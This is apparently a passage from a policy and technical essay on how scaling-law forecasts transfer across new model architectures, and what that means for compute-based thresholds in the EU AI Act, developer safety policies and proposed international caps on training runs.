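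The forecast fell further short in Wang and colleagues' longer training runs. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of the hybrid and the transformer on 150 billion tokens. For the hybrid, that was about 130 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 in the longest comparable ladder run. The frozen formulas implied an advantage of 0.026 nats for the hybrid, but the measured advantage was 0.050. The transformer reused settings tuned for the hybrid, which may have widened the measured gap. The best learning rate for the hybrid was also 3.6 times the predicted one. A ladder trained at one ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore a weak basis for forecasting a model that will train for much longer, as most commercial models do.

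Forecasts for ordinary transformers have errors of this size too. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted formulas to 221 of the original Chinchilla runs, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and used them to predict 24 larger runs. The average error was 1.34 percent with a power law and 0.79 percent with a curved surface in the logarithms of model size and data. The choice of formula mattered about as much here as the change of architecture did in the hybrid studies.

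Beam, the largest recent case, combines 256 experts per layer with a mixture of local and global attention. Reflection reports that the model's loss matched the prediction. If the largest test model used about one-fifteenth of the final compute, the last step of the extrapolation was short. The result therefore supports testing models close to full size more than forecasting from much smaller ones.

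### Whether a short calibration is enough

If exponents are shared across architectures, a developer needs only the new coefficients and the best split, which a handful of runs at 10^20 FLOPs would provide. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) supports this view, calling scaling laws "surprisingly portable" across changes in architecture, numerical precision and sparsity. Most direct comparisons agree with it to within their errors. Neither the components added to transformers after 2017 nor recurrence in the Olmo experiments changed the slope much.

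But a long forecast needs more than agreement within the errors. If the exponent differs from the borrowed value by 10 percent, as it might for a mixture-of-experts model, extrapolating over five orders of magnitude of compute produces a threefold error in equivalent compute.

The opposing view is that some gains appear only near full scale, so each architecture needs its own tests up to roughly that size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes advances that already help small models from those whose benefits emerge as compute grows. Testing only small models would miss the second kind.

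The best-documented example suggests that this forecasting error is avoidable. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubled between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs, a range that a university laboratory can afford. Runs at several small budgets were enough to show that the gain was growing, though not how far the growth would continue. A series of runs reaching 10^22 FLOPs would also have exposed the flaw in Kaplan's rule for splitting compute. Smoothly growing gains show up in small runs, so testing would miss a change entirely only if the curve bent above the largest budget tested.

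A better reason for large test runs is that some designs fail to train at all, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion parameters. Reflection found that routing in mixture-of-experts models can become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training, so it gradually reduced the adjustments that keep the experts evenly loaded.

For routine changes, Reflection measures the compute-equivalent gain of each proposed change on the ladder, accepts the change only if the gain is reliable across model sizes, and treats anything below 5 percent as noise. It occasionally combines many of the accepted changes and trains the next-largest model, which becomes the new baseline only if its loss matches the projection. This is a sensible compromise because it catches changes that work separately but not together, without requiring a large run for each one.

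A short calibration is usually enough for a changed component. An unfamiliar design needs testing that uses a few percent of the final run's compute, most of it in one or two large runs. A forecast for more than about 100 times the compute of those large runs should have a wide range.

### Thresholds based on compute

Some laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs in total. A new architecture can change how capable a model trained with that much compute is.

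Beam's pretraining used about a third of the threshold, although the Act counts all training, and four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips would add to the total. Estimates of the compute a dense model would need to match that pretraining fall on both sides of the threshold. The constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture-of-experts models gives 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below it. Extending Ludziejewski's joint law gives about 1.4 × 10^25, just above it, and Tian's law gives about 4 × 10^25. All three figures are rough, since Beam trained for far longer than the compute-optimal amount and the laws come from much smaller runs.

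To adjust a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for a new architecture, a regulator would divide it by the architecture's compute-equivalent gain at that scale. Suppose tests at 10^20 FLOPs show a twofold gain. If the gain is the same at every scale, the adjusted threshold is 5 × 10^24 FLOPs. If the scaling exponents are instead 0.10 for the old architecture and 0.11 for the new one, the gain at 10^25 FLOPs is 5.7-fold and the adjusted threshold is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOPs.

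Other kinds of progress add to the problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. To keep covering the same abilities, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop after one year to about 3 × 10^24 at the slow end and 2 × 10^23 at the fast end. If this continues long enough, dangerous models could be trainable on hardware that nobody monitors. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms and designate models below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

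Developers' own safety rules can have the same weakness. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed. Effective compute combines FLOPs with algorithmic improvements. The policy also required an assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. If a new model used the same FLOPs as its predecessor but the steeper architecture from the example above, the gain of 2 measured at small scale would fall below the fourfold threshold, even though the true gain at 10^25 FLOPs would be 5.7.

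A rule based on measurements of the finished model, such as its loss or a capability score, avoids this dependence on forecasts.

### Caps on the size of training runs

Scale-dependent gains also affect proposals to limit compute. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate a cap alone would soon stop working, so the draft also calls for restrictions on algorithmic research.

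Forethought argues that this underrates the cap. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, it compares progress between 2017 and 2025 with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOPs, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for nearly all of that improvement. If future improvements are similar, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

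Some plans would let training runs grow while holding back new algorithms. Forethought expects these plans to fail, because larger budgets make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would by then have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have overlooked it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because growing budgets made those algorithms worth looking for. Under a lasting cap, they would turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Progress under a cap would then be faster than past progress at fixed compute suggests. Automated search makes this more plausible, because its bias towards designs that do well in small models would be an advantage if the law kept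 the final model small.

The evidence on both sides is mostly about pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, because small models usually succeed too rarely to learn from their successes, but it concedes that nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Epoch AI concludes that a dependence on larger training runs could hold back rapid software progress by AI systems that improve themselves, but that the net effect is unclear.
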